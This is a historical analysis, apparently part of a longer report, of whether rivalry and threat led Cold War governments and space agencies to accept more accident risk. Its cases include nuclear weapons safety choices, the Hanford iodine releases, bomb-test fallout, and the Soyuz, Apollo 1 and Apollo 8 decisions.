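Defenders of the Thule flight could reasonably call it a safety measure. If the radar stopped transmitting, someone overhead could tell whether the cause was a power cut or a nuclear attack before a president made a terrible mistake. But Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such precautions can create new dangers. If the burning bomber had hit the radar station instead of the ice, American headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together, as it expected to in an attack.

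Sagan found a similar problem in the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots believed that a war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

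Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and there is little time to recover. Extra safety devices add parts and new interactions between them. The devices may also make people less vigilant, or more willing to run the system hard because they trust the backup.

The two strong links in a modern warhead meet the official limit only if their failures are independent. If one crash in 10,000 would defeat both links, the risk that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A third link would hardly help if the same crash defeated it too.

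Todd La Porte studied organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In his 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, he objected that Sagan had turned a description of how some organisations stay reliable into a theory that promised safety. A device that occasionally causes trouble can still be worth having if it prevents more trouble than it causes. Weapons have several safeguards because some may fail, as happened at Goldsboro, where several failed and one held.

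The overall record also seems to favour the optimists, though luck can explain a clean record here, as it can with rocket launches. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the weapons physicist Ray Kidder told Congress that the safety record of American nuclear weapons was "perfect", in the sense that none had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The Defense Department listed 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 1 in 20 chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 19% chance that none of them caused one. The record therefore rules out very careless handling, but it cannot show that the risk was anywhere near as low as one in a million.

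Sagan's argument is a problem for the fourth view even if threatened leaders want to be careful. They may add precautions that make their forces more complicated, and so accept a risk they haven't measured.

### Warheads without the safer explosive

In December 1990 three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reported to Congress on the safety of the American nuclear stockpile. They reviewed decisions from the tensest years of the late Cold War, which was then ending, and recorded what some of the safer options would have required giving up.

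One of these options was insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 to 1,300. Detonation of a warhead's explosive could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind with plutonium, even without a nuclear explosion. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier and bulkier. It entered the stockpile in 1979, and at the start of 1990 only a quarter of American weapons had it.

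The House Armed Services Committee's panel looked closely at the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 officials had chosen conventional explosive for it because they wanted the missile to carry eight warheads over its full range. With the safer explosive, they would have had to accept one of three penalties:

- a modest reduction in the explosive power of each warhead;
- a loss of perhaps 10% of the missile's range;
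- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The warheads also sat around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could itself detonate. The worry was that someone might drop a missile while loading it onto a submarine, setting off the motor and then the warheads. Using a less dangerous propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%.

This looks like a reasoned trade-off, with options, drawbacks and a military purpose. The officials had considered the danger and judged that the safer explosive would make very little difference, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. By 1990 that judgment looked less reliable, and the trade-off riskier than it had first appeared. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate explosions in three dimensions, and the results showed that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was higher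 for some warheads than experts had believed.

Not all officials accepted the new worries. In May 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the W88 "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed", the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The panel asked for a review of whether to redesign the missile, noting that the country's strategic needs had changed. The United States kept the W88 and used conventional explosive again when it refurbished the warhead about thirty years later. The end of the Cold War made the extra range and the eighth warhead less valuable, but by then a redesign would have meant delay, expense and perhaps new nuclear tests.

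Other weapons did come off alert. Since 1974 experts had warned about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile on bombers that stood loaded beside runways. A fire during an engine-start drill might have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. Cheney removed the missile from alert in June 1990. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert and ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear artillery shells and other short-range weapons from overseas. Retirements like these had mostly resolved the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

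The reduced threat probably explains why decision-makers accepted less accident risk in the 1991 withdrawals, although Bush was mainly pursuing arms control. The SRAM-A decision is harder to interpret, because within a few years the Berlin Wall had fallen, new simulations had raised estimates of the danger, and the press had made the problem public. The panel noted that Cheney acted after the public disclosure. Still, experts had warned about the missile for 16 years of the Cold War without getting it taken off alert.

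### What safety was allowed to cost

In 1984, the Pentagon's rule called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". That wording puts readiness first and limits safety to what readiness allows. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the stockpile had developed in much the same way, with priority given to explosive power, payload and range.

Most of the safety measures described here fit this pattern. The two-man rule and the 1971 agreement required little or no loss of striking power. Coded locks were first installed on weapons in Europe, where they helped make the deployment acceptable, while the Navy's submarines operated without outside codes. Safety measures that would have reduced a missile's range or the number of warheads it carried were rejected, as with the W88.

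The military did give up some weapons and practices for safety during the Cold War, and this reduced accident risk. But it usually had a substitute by then, so what it gave up had become less useful. Missiles had taken over from the airborne bombers before the Thule crash. By the late 1980s the Pentagon had barred unmodified B28 bombs from runway alert, according to an official report posted by The Black Vault, and it was replacing other older bombs on alert with safer versions.

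Safety measures that barely affected readiness were not always adopted quickly, either. Sandia's system of strong and weak links was, in the panel's judgement, relatively simple and inexpensive, and it hardly affected what a weapon could do. Yet a task force appointed by President Ronald Reagan found that engineers had identified ways to improve the stockpile's safety in 1973, but nobody had started modifying existing weapons until 1984. In 1990 almost half the stockpile still lacked the system. The delay spanned both détente and the renewed tension of the early 1980s, so neither a calmer rivalry nor a more frightening one explains it very well. The panel attributed it mainly to the Pentagon's decision to give building new weapons priority over fixing old ones within a limited budget.

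## Did accepted risk follow the threat? The atomic bomb, plutonium and test fallout

Making and testing nuclear weapons was dangerous, as was storing and flying them. In 1942 American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. From late 1944 the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released radioactive iodine over nearby farms, and from 1951 bomb tests in Nevada spread fallout across much of the country. The US government took all these risks, first while facing Germany and Japan and then while facing the Soviet Union. If fear of a rival determined how much risk it accepted, that risk should have risen and fallen with the threat.

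### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley, California, whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton at Compton's lakeside holiday home, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

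Compton left two accounts of what would have stopped the project. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he set a standard close to proof. Nobody should ever make a bomb, he wrote, unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. The limit of about three in a million, which accepts some risk, comes from Pearl Buck's interview with him three years later. Horgan gives that limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

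When a 1975 article revived Buck's story, Hans Bethe replied that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe thought there had never been any odds to weigh. He told Horgan that he had worked through the problem at Berkeley and quickly found the reaction incredibly unlikely, but that Compton never saw his calculations. Just after the war, Bethe had been a little more guarded, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

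The fullest early version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.
2. The most dangerous reaction is between two nitrogen nuclei. To overstate the gain, the physicists assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about the most it plausibly could.
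3. The hot nuclei share their energy with electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. The losses exceed the gains at every temperature. The ratio between them, which the report calls the safety factor, is smallest at extreme temperatures, where it falls to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.
5. To start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, because the energy would leak out of a smaller one. That would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium.
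6. In a ball that large, light would also bounce off the hot electrons and carry away still more energy, putting the fire out within a few hundred metres.

The physicists nonetheless called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and rested on very little experimental data. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that the nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, and that real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, by Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air whose nitrogen was far more reactive than real nitrogen. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

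These later checks count against the idea that fear of Germany had distorted the physicists' judgement. If it had, they should have found more danger after the war, but they found less. One small piece of evidence supports the idea. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first bomb test, because the calculations then had extrapolated further from known facts. But Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, and the contrast made it look safe.

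The process was weaker than the result. Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country were prone to motivated thinking. He also doubts that they had reason for much confidence in their calculations. In 1954 their successors at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form of lithium they were counting on.

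Ord is right that the Bravo error shows how badly excellent physicists can miscalculate, but it is less clear that the ignition argument was vulnerable to the same kind of mistake. The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, and the actual yield was triple that because the physicists had overlooked one reaction. In 1946 Konopinski and his colleagues sought an upper bound, so they deliberately assumed that the most dangerous known reaction happened much more readily than they believed it did. They could still have missed another way of burning, as they acknowledged. Bethe's quick calculation in 1942 may have had less margin for error.

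A similar worry arose in Germany. Ord quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a fission reaction would stay under control. Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet that had turned into "a glowing star", but he also joked about it. Speer's account suggests that Hitler lost interest in the work mainly because he expected little benefit from it.

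At the height of their fear of Germany, the Americans checked whether a bomb might end the world, though they kept developing the bomb while they did so. In both of his accounts, Compton would have preferred defeat to a serious chance of extinction. But the calculations were so reassuring that he never had to choose. We therefore can't tell from this episode how large a chance of catastrophe he or anyone else would have accepted to beat Hitler.

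### Iodine from the plutonium works

Hanford's managers did have to choose, because their plant released radioactive iodine during normal operation. Its reactors turned some of their uranium fuel into plutonium and also produced iodine-131. Workers removed the fuel, stored it for a while and dissolved it in nitric acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel sent most of the iodine up the stack. It settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland. The federal health agency ATSDR reports in *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* that children under about five in three nearby counties received the highest doses.

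Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it decays while the fuel is stored, a step known as cooling. About 3% is left after 40 days and less than 0.02% after 100 days. But each extra day of cooling delayed the plutonium in that batch by a day.

The delay mattered much more at the start than later. Once fuel is moving through the plant steadily, longer cooling keeps more fuel in storage but doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium that comes out each month. Increasing the cooling time from 40 days to 100 loses two months' output, but only once. In the summer of 1945, that loss would have moved the first plutonium bomb from July to September.

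Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*, reconstructed the releases from daily plant records. The table combines his figures with a rough estimate of how long the fuel had cooled. The estimate is based on a December 1949 experiment in which two tons of fuel released about 10,000 curies after 17 days of cooling. It also assumes that the plant dissolved two tons a day, about what two or three reactors would have supplied at their design power of 250 megawatts, allowing for shutdowns. Halving or doubling that amount changes the estimated cooling times by only eight days.

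| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Estimated average cooling |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 2,100 | – |
| 1945 | 555,000 | about 40 days |
| 1946 | 96,000 | about 60 days |
| 1947 | 32,000 | about 70 days |
| December 1947 alone | 260 | about 100 days |
| 1948 to 1972 | about 55,000 | eventually about six months |

(The last row subtracts Heeb's total from the 740,000 curies that ATSDR gives for the plant's whole life. The six months comes from a National Academies review, which also says that in the first few years the plant processed fuel after "only a few days of cooling". That can't have been typical. At five days, fewer than 40 tons of fuel would have released all the iodine of 1945, and the plant could get through that much in three weeks.)

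The hurry of 1945 fits the reasoned trade. The country was at war, the first few kilograms of plutonium were worth far more than later ones, and hurrying exposed the neighbours to more iodine. The timing within the year fits much less well. Monthly releases were about 2,000 curies in February and March. They reached 74,000 in May, when Germany surrendered, and peaked at 92,000 in October, after Japan had surrendered. About half of the year's iodine escaped from September onwards. By the cooling estimate, the fuel that workers dissolved in October had come out of the reactors around the time of the surrender ceremony, so managers could have left it in storage without affecting the war.

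Over the next two years, the releases fell as the threat grew. Relations with the Soviet Union steadily worsened, and in March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for money to contain it. Yet Hanford's monthly release fell by a factor of about 350 between October 1945 and December 1947. Part of the fall came from lower output, since one of the three reactors shut down in March 1946, but most came from longer cooling.

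Technical learning explains the improvement better than public protest, which can't be the cause because the government kept the releases secret until the 1980s. According to Heeb, control of releases was new and still being developed in those years. The plant later added filters and chemical scrubbers. The end of the rush for the first bombs also helped, because it made longer cooling easier to accept. The Cold War was frightening, but by 1947 delaying a batch of plutonium by two weeks would not have changed who was ahead.

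### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford deliberately returned to short cooling. Workers dissolved two tons of fuel that had been out of the reactor for about 17 days, and they bypassed the plant's filters so that all the iodine would escape. Uncooled fuel was called "green", and the experiment became known as the Green Run. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee* report states that the experiment was meant to test whether distant instruments could detect a secret release. The United States wanted to use this method to monitor plutonium production in the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb three months earlier.

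Published estimates of the iodine release had ranged from about 4,000 to 7,800 curies. The original team had tried to measure the iodine directly, but got a value about a hundred times too low and discarded it. Maurice Robkin, the nuclear engineer who chaired the subcommittee, instead estimated the iodine from xenon, another gas the fuel released. He corrected the team's calibration, lowering the xenon figure from 29,000 curies to 16,000. Fuel of that age should hold 0.8 curies of iodine for each curie of xenon, and about 85% of the iodine should have reached the air, which gives 11,000 curies. A document found later suggested 9,000 was more likely.

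Either figure is less than 2% of what Hanford released over its lifetime, but the single night's release was about a third of the total for 1947. If 100 days was still the normal cooling time, each ton of this fuel held more than a thousand times as much iodine as usual.

This is the clearest sign in the Hanford record that a threat raised accepted risk. The plant, the chemistry and the secrecy were much the same as before, and Hanford's staff had spent years learning how to avoid such a release. The difference was the news about the rival. The main doubt is whether that news caused the experiment. The full details were still classified when Robkin published his analysis in 1992, and the Air Force had been working on ways to detect Soviet plants since before the Soviet test. The Green Run also didn't speed up bomb production, since its purpose was to help the government learn how fast the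 Soviet Union was producing bombs.

### The same process at Mayak

The Soviet Union built its own plutonium works, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals. The plant used a similar process and started up in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In early 1949 corrosion forced the operators to empty the first reactor. The country had no second load of uranium, so workers recovered the intensely radioactive fuel for reuse and received large doses.

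In 1950 and 1951 the average worker in Mayak's chemical plant received around 100 rem a year, about 20 times the present American limit. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness, a condition hardly known elsewhere, in roughly 1,500 of the plant's workers. Hanford's wartime limit of a tenth of a roentgen a day allowed about 30 rem a year, but most workers there recorded far less.

Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak also released nearly three million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. Hanford pumped water from the Columbia through its reactors and straight back into the river. But the Columbia is much larger, and the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project found that even in the mid-1960s, when eight reactors were running and river releases were at their highest, doses from the river were much smaller than those from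 the iodine released in the 1940s.

Comparing the two plants can't show how much of the difference was due to fear. Soviet leaders faced an enemy with a nuclear monopoly, but they also had a ruined economy, very little uranium and a police state in which workers could hardly refuse. Any of these other conditions would also have raised the doses.

The worst exposures came after the first Soviet bomb worked in August 1949. Nearly all the waste in the Techa went in between March 1950 and November 1951, and doses in the chemical plant peaked in the same period. As at Hanford, the harm was greatest while the plant was expanding production, shortly after the race to build a first bomb had ended. It fell over the following years as the operators improved the plant and began putting the waste in a small lake instead, which created a new problem. Fear may have kept rising after the Korean War began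 in June 1950, which would explain the pressure to produce but not why the doses fell before the war ended.

### Bringing the tests home

Los Alamos scientists were thinking about fallout well before the first Nevada bomb test. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air. After the first test, in New Mexico, the United States moved its testing to remote Pacific atolls. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, considered test sites inside the country in the late 1940s but shelved the idea because it believed only a national emergency could justify it.

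The Korean War created an emergency by tying up the ships and troops that Pacific tests needed and raising fears of a wider war, for which Los Alamos would need new designs quickly. In August 1950 a group of scientists, including Teller and Fermi, met to discuss the radiation hazard of a test site in the United States. According to their notes, they accepted that some people would probably receive a little more radiation than doctors considered absolutely safe. Truman approved the Nevada site in December, a few weeks after China entered the war, and the first test there took place on 27 January 1951.

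Officials had said in advance what level of threat would change their decision, and they changed it when the threat reached that level. Fallout had not become any safer in the meantime. But the war affected the options as well as the stakes, because it made testing in the Pacific slower and harder. The commission also tried to limit the harm by choosing a dry site with few people directly downwind and postponing many shots when the wind was wrong.

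Once the Nevada site existed, testing there no longer depended on an emergency, and it continued after the Korean War ended in July 1953. When commissioners discussed complaints about fallout in February 1955, Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests." Two years later another commissioner, the chemist Willard Libby, answered Albert Schweitzer's appeal against testing by arguing that the risk from fallout was small and controlled, whereas abandoning the tests would put the survival of the free world at risk. This is the threshold argument, with a small *pA* against a large *dL*. The argument depended on the commission's own estimate of the harm, and the commission had an interest in a low estimate. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, some 200 times Hanford's lifetime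 total.

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose yield Los Alamos had badly underestimated, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The United States was in a hurry. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, and Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry.

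The error about lithium-7 was a gap in knowledge, and there is no sign that fear of the Soviet Union contributed to it. The decision about the weather is more telling. The night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable, with some blowing towards inhabited islands. The commanders went ahead, but they expected the bomb to be a third as powerful as it was, so they accepted a smaller risk than they actually ran. Afterwards they greatly enlarged the area that ships had to avoid, and set off the next bomb in the series within four weeks.

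### Why testing moved underground

Bravo made fallout a public issue around the world. Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and a petition in Japan gathered tens of millions of signatures. In the United States, the chemist Linus Pauling organised thousands of scientists against the tests, and researchers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions.

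In November 1958, a year after Sputnik, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. American fear of the supposed missile gap was close to its height, so if accepted risk simply followed the threat, we would expect testing to continue. The approaching halt also led to more testing in the short run. American tests rose from about 30 in 1957 to 77 in 1958 as the laboratories hurried to finish, responding more to the deadline than to any news from Moscow.

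The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. In this case, risk and threat rose together. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at 50 megatons. Its designers had planned for 100 but replaced a layer of uranium with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. The Soviet government was using the test to display its strength, but it was still willing to reduce the harm when doing so did not weaken the display.

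In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The rivalry went on, and both sides kept building missiles. For the rest of the 1960s the United States carried out more tests a year than it had in most of the 1950s, but it did so underground, which the treaty allowed as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. An experiment in Nevada in 1957 had shown that a deep enough tunnel could contain an explosion, so the governments could give up open-air tests without giving up new weapons. They did not ban underground tests, because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to detect cheating.

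Protest and technical learning both seem to have been necessary. The governments would have had little reason to pay for tunnels and shafts without the protest. If they had been unable to test underground, the protesters would have been asking them to stop developing weapons altogether, which public pressure had never achieved for longer than three years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped too, but it complicates a simple link between threat and risk, because it left both leaders more afraid of war and readier to make a deal with the enemy who had frightened them.

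The treaty had a measurable effect. Wiescher and Langanke note that tests had roughly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s, and that the level then fell quickly as plants absorbed it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air. France stopped in 1974, although the Soviet threat it gave as its reason for having a bomb was no smaller than before. By then, Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice, and French engineers had prepared to test underground.

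## Rivalry or deadline? The Moon programmes of the 1960s and today

In the race to the Moon, each side could see its rival trying to get there first, and each also faced deadlines. President John F. Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and Soviet leaders liked their flights to coincide with political occasions. News about the rival and deadline pressure sometimes came at different times, which gives some idea of which one managers responded to. Losing would have damaged either country's prestige but not threatened its independence, so these cases are better evidence about rivalry than about fear of attack.

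### Voskhod and Soyuz

By early 1964 the United States was preparing Gemini, a spacecraft for two astronauts. The Soviet Union had only the Vostok capsule, which carried one cosmonaut in an ejection seat. Engineers under the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, made room for three by removing the ejection seat and pressure suits. On 12 October 1964 Vladimir Komarov, Konstantin Feoktistov and Boris Yegorov took off in the converted capsule, called Voskhod 1, and landed safely the next day. A cabin leak would have killed them, and they had no way to escape if the rocket failed early in the launch. The new version had flown only once before, without a crew, six days earlier.

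The two extra seats did little to bring a Moon landing closer, but they let the Soviet Union fly a crew of more than one before Gemini did. In his diary that February, Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote that Korolev had orders to fly three people and could not see how to do it in the time available. The entry predates the flight, so it is good evidence of pressure from above. Historians still dispute whether the idea began with Nikita Khrushchev or with Korolev, who liked being first.

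Soviet crews kept flying without pressure suits, a shortcut first taken to beat Gemini, even after the Moon race was over. In June 1971, when NASA had already landed on the Moon three times, the cabin of Soyuz 11 lost pressure on the way home, and all three cosmonauts died. The shortcut had become normal practice, much as NASA later came to accept O-ring damage before the Challenger accident.

Soyuz 1 was a more reckless flight than Voskhod 1, because its managers had already seen three uncrewed tests of the spacecraft go wrong. The first craft went out of control in November 1966, and its self-destruct charge blew it up on the way down. The second never left the pad, where its escape rocket fired by mistake and started a fire that killed at least one person. The third came back in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield. RussianSpaceWeb reports that after the first failure,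 managers judged another uncrewed double test unnecessary and planned to fly crews as early as 29 January 1967 if the next solo flight went well.

Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. Three more cosmonauts were due to follow in a second craft and dock with his. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, so controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him to return early. The parachutes failed, and he became the first person to die on a spaceflight. The Space Review, drawing on transcripts of the flight, concludes that the spacecraft was "incontrovertibly not ready for crewed flight".

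The faults that managers knew about did not kill Komarov, though. According to The Space Review, the leading theories are that the main parachute jammed in its container and that the second Soyuz had the same defect. If his solar panel had opened, all four cosmonauts would probably have died. Another uncrewed flight with a capsule prepared in the same way might well have exposed the problem.

Many accounts blame politicians for the launch of Soyuz 1. RussianSpaceWeb describes bosses demanding a "space spectacular" as soon as possible. Dmitri Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for the space industry, supposedly wanted a success before a communist summit at Karlovy Vary. In one story repeated by Smithsonian Magazine, he threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations if he refused to fly. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who later emigrated, wrote that the party had ordered the launch and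 that Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, had refused to certify the capsule. A popular book adds that Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, helped write a memo listing 203 faults, but that story depends on an account a former KGB officer gave decades later.

Notes from the time are less dramatic. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Mishin's record of a meeting on 17 January 1967 shows that Komarov himself pressed to move quickly to crewed flights. Mishin's deputy heard similar impatience from Gagarin, and Kamanin was pleased that the failures had shown the need for a pilot on board. These men's careers depended on flying, and nobody had asked them to choose between a spring launch and a safe one. There is good evidence that people at every level wanted to fly soon, but much weaker evidence that an order from the top overrode engineers who were trying to stop.

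When Komarov flew in 1967, the American threat had just receded because a fire in January had grounded Apollo. The Soviet managers knew this, and if they had mainly feared being overtaken, they could have used some of that time for another test. But no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while ten Gemini crews had, so they may have seen a rare chance to catch up. Stafford and his colleagues' model of races predicts the most danger from a capable competitor that is somewhat behind, which describes the Soviet programme at the time rather well.

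### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo capsule, on top of an unfuelled rocket. Fire broke out in the cabin, which held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. All three died within minutes.

NASA's review board could not identify the exact source of the spark, but it probably came from faulty wiring. The board blamed the conditions that had turned a spark into a disaster:

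- a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen;
- large amounts of material that could burn;
- vulnerable wiring, and plumbing that carried a flammable coolant;
- no quick way for the crew to get out, and poor arrangements for rescue.

It also found bad workmanship and poor quality control, and concluded that the project team had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

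The board blamed neither the Soviet Union nor the schedule for the fire, but the flight director Gene Kranz did blame the schedule. In his memoir he recalled telling his team that they had been too "gung ho" about it and had ignored problems they saw every day. But sixteen American crews had already flown in pure oxygen without a fire, which gave managers a reason unrelated to haste to think the oxygen was safe.

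NASA then rebuilt the capsule with a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. The next crew did not fly until October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. NASA therefore accepted less risk even though it still faced both Soviet competition and Kennedy's deadline. The Soviet Union took eighteen months to fly another crew after Komarov's death.

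### Why Apollo 8 went to the Moon

In August 1968 NASA decided that its second Apollo crew, Frank Borman, Jim Lovell and Bill Anders, might fly around the Moon that December instead of staying close to Earth. Nobody had flown in the redesigned capsule or on the Saturn V rocket that would launch them. On its last test flight, in April, the rocket had shaken violently, two engines had shut down early and a third had failed to restart.

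There were two obvious reasons to hurry. The lunar module, which would land astronauts on the Moon, had arrived with so many problems that it would not be ready until early 1969. The Soviet Union was also testing Zond, a stripped-down Soyuz that could carry cosmonauts around the Moon without landing.

| | Soviet programme | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | | George Low and Christopher Kraft push for an early flight into lunar orbit |
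| March–April 1968 | Zond 4 flies; the CIA predicts a crewed flight around the Moon | The second Saturn V test goes badly |
| June–July | | Lunar module falls further behind |
| August | | Low proposes sending Apollo 8; the administrator, James Webb, tentatively agrees |
| September | Zond 5 flies around the Moon and returns | |
| October | Soyuz 3 carries a cosmonaut | Apollo 7 succeeds |
| November | Zond 6 loses cabin pressure and crashes on return | NASA gives final approval, before Zond 6 lands |

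Borman always said that the Soviet Union was the reason Apollo 8 went to the Moon. In his 1988 autobiography, quoted by The Space Review, he recalled that Deke Slayton, who assigned the crews, told him the CIA had heard of a Soviet plan to fly by the Moon in 1968. He later called Apollo "just a battle in the cold war", according to Air & Space's *To Boldly Go*. The CIA's own estimate was more cautious. In April 1968 it thought the Soviets would probably attempt a fly-by, partly to make Apollo look less impressive, but more likely in 1969 than in 1968.

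The written record suggests that the lunar module prompted the decision. According to the chronology posted by Apollo Explorer, Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, concluded over the summer that only a 1968 flight of this rocket and capsule would keep Kennedy's deadline within reach. American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph* says that he and Kraft, the director of flight operations, had wanted such a flight since late 1967 to learn about navigation and communications far from Earth. The Space Review found no mention of the Soviet plans in NASA's official records of the decision or in Low's diary.

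This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intelligence was secret. Air & Space reports that Low had his assistant destroy one memo after it was read and keep no copy. But two other facts also suggest that the Soviet flights mattered less than the lander. Webb received regular CIA briefings on the Soviet programme, yet Low's proposal shocked him. Kraft insisted on orbiting the Moon rather than just looping past it, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. A loop would have been enough to beat Zond, and it would have been safer because the capsule could coast home, whereas a crew in lunar orbit depended on a single engine to leave. Kraft's choice made sense mainly as practice for a landing.

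NASA would almost certainly have tested the lunar module near Earth as planned if it had been ready, whatever the CIA was reporting. Without Zond, Low would still have had his deadline and would probably have made the same proposal. The Soviet flights may have made Washington quicker to agree, and may have helped persuade Borman.

Estimates of the danger differed widely. At a meeting on 14 August, one manager, probably Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston space centre, called the plan "the minimum risk of all Apollo plans". Anders later said that he had given the crew about a one-in-three chance of not coming back, and Borman's wife, Susan, recalled Kraft agreeing to odds of fifty-fifty. The manager was comparing ways of reaching the Moon, and a flight without the lander would at least test the journey on its own. The pessimistic odds are people's memories, long afterwards, of a frightening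 time. NASA had stopped calculating such numbers, so nobody could check either view.

The managers did limit the risk. Webb withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had flown. The mission plan, described in a document posted by American Spacecraft, let the crew stay in Earth orbit if a problem appeared before they left for the Moon, or swing around the Moon and come home if one appeared later. But Apollo 8 carried no lunar module. In April 1970 the Apollo 13 crew survived an explosion by using theirs as a lifeboat, and the same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed everyone aboard.

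Apollo 8 entered lunar orbit on 24 December 1968 and returned safely. The Soviet Union could have tried to get there first, because the Moon was well placed for a launch from Soviet territory earlier that month. Alexei Leonov, who was training to command the flight, later wrote that he had been ready. His superiors held back because Zond 6 had just failed, although they could see from NASA's announcements that waiting probably meant losing. The side that was behind therefore showed the clearest restraint in the Moon race, twenty months after a cosmonaut's death.

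### After the race was won

When Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969, the United States won the race and met Kennedy's deadline on the same day. NASA's next decisions therefore can't show whether the rivalry or the deadline had been driving it, but they can show how much accident risk the agency would accept without either.

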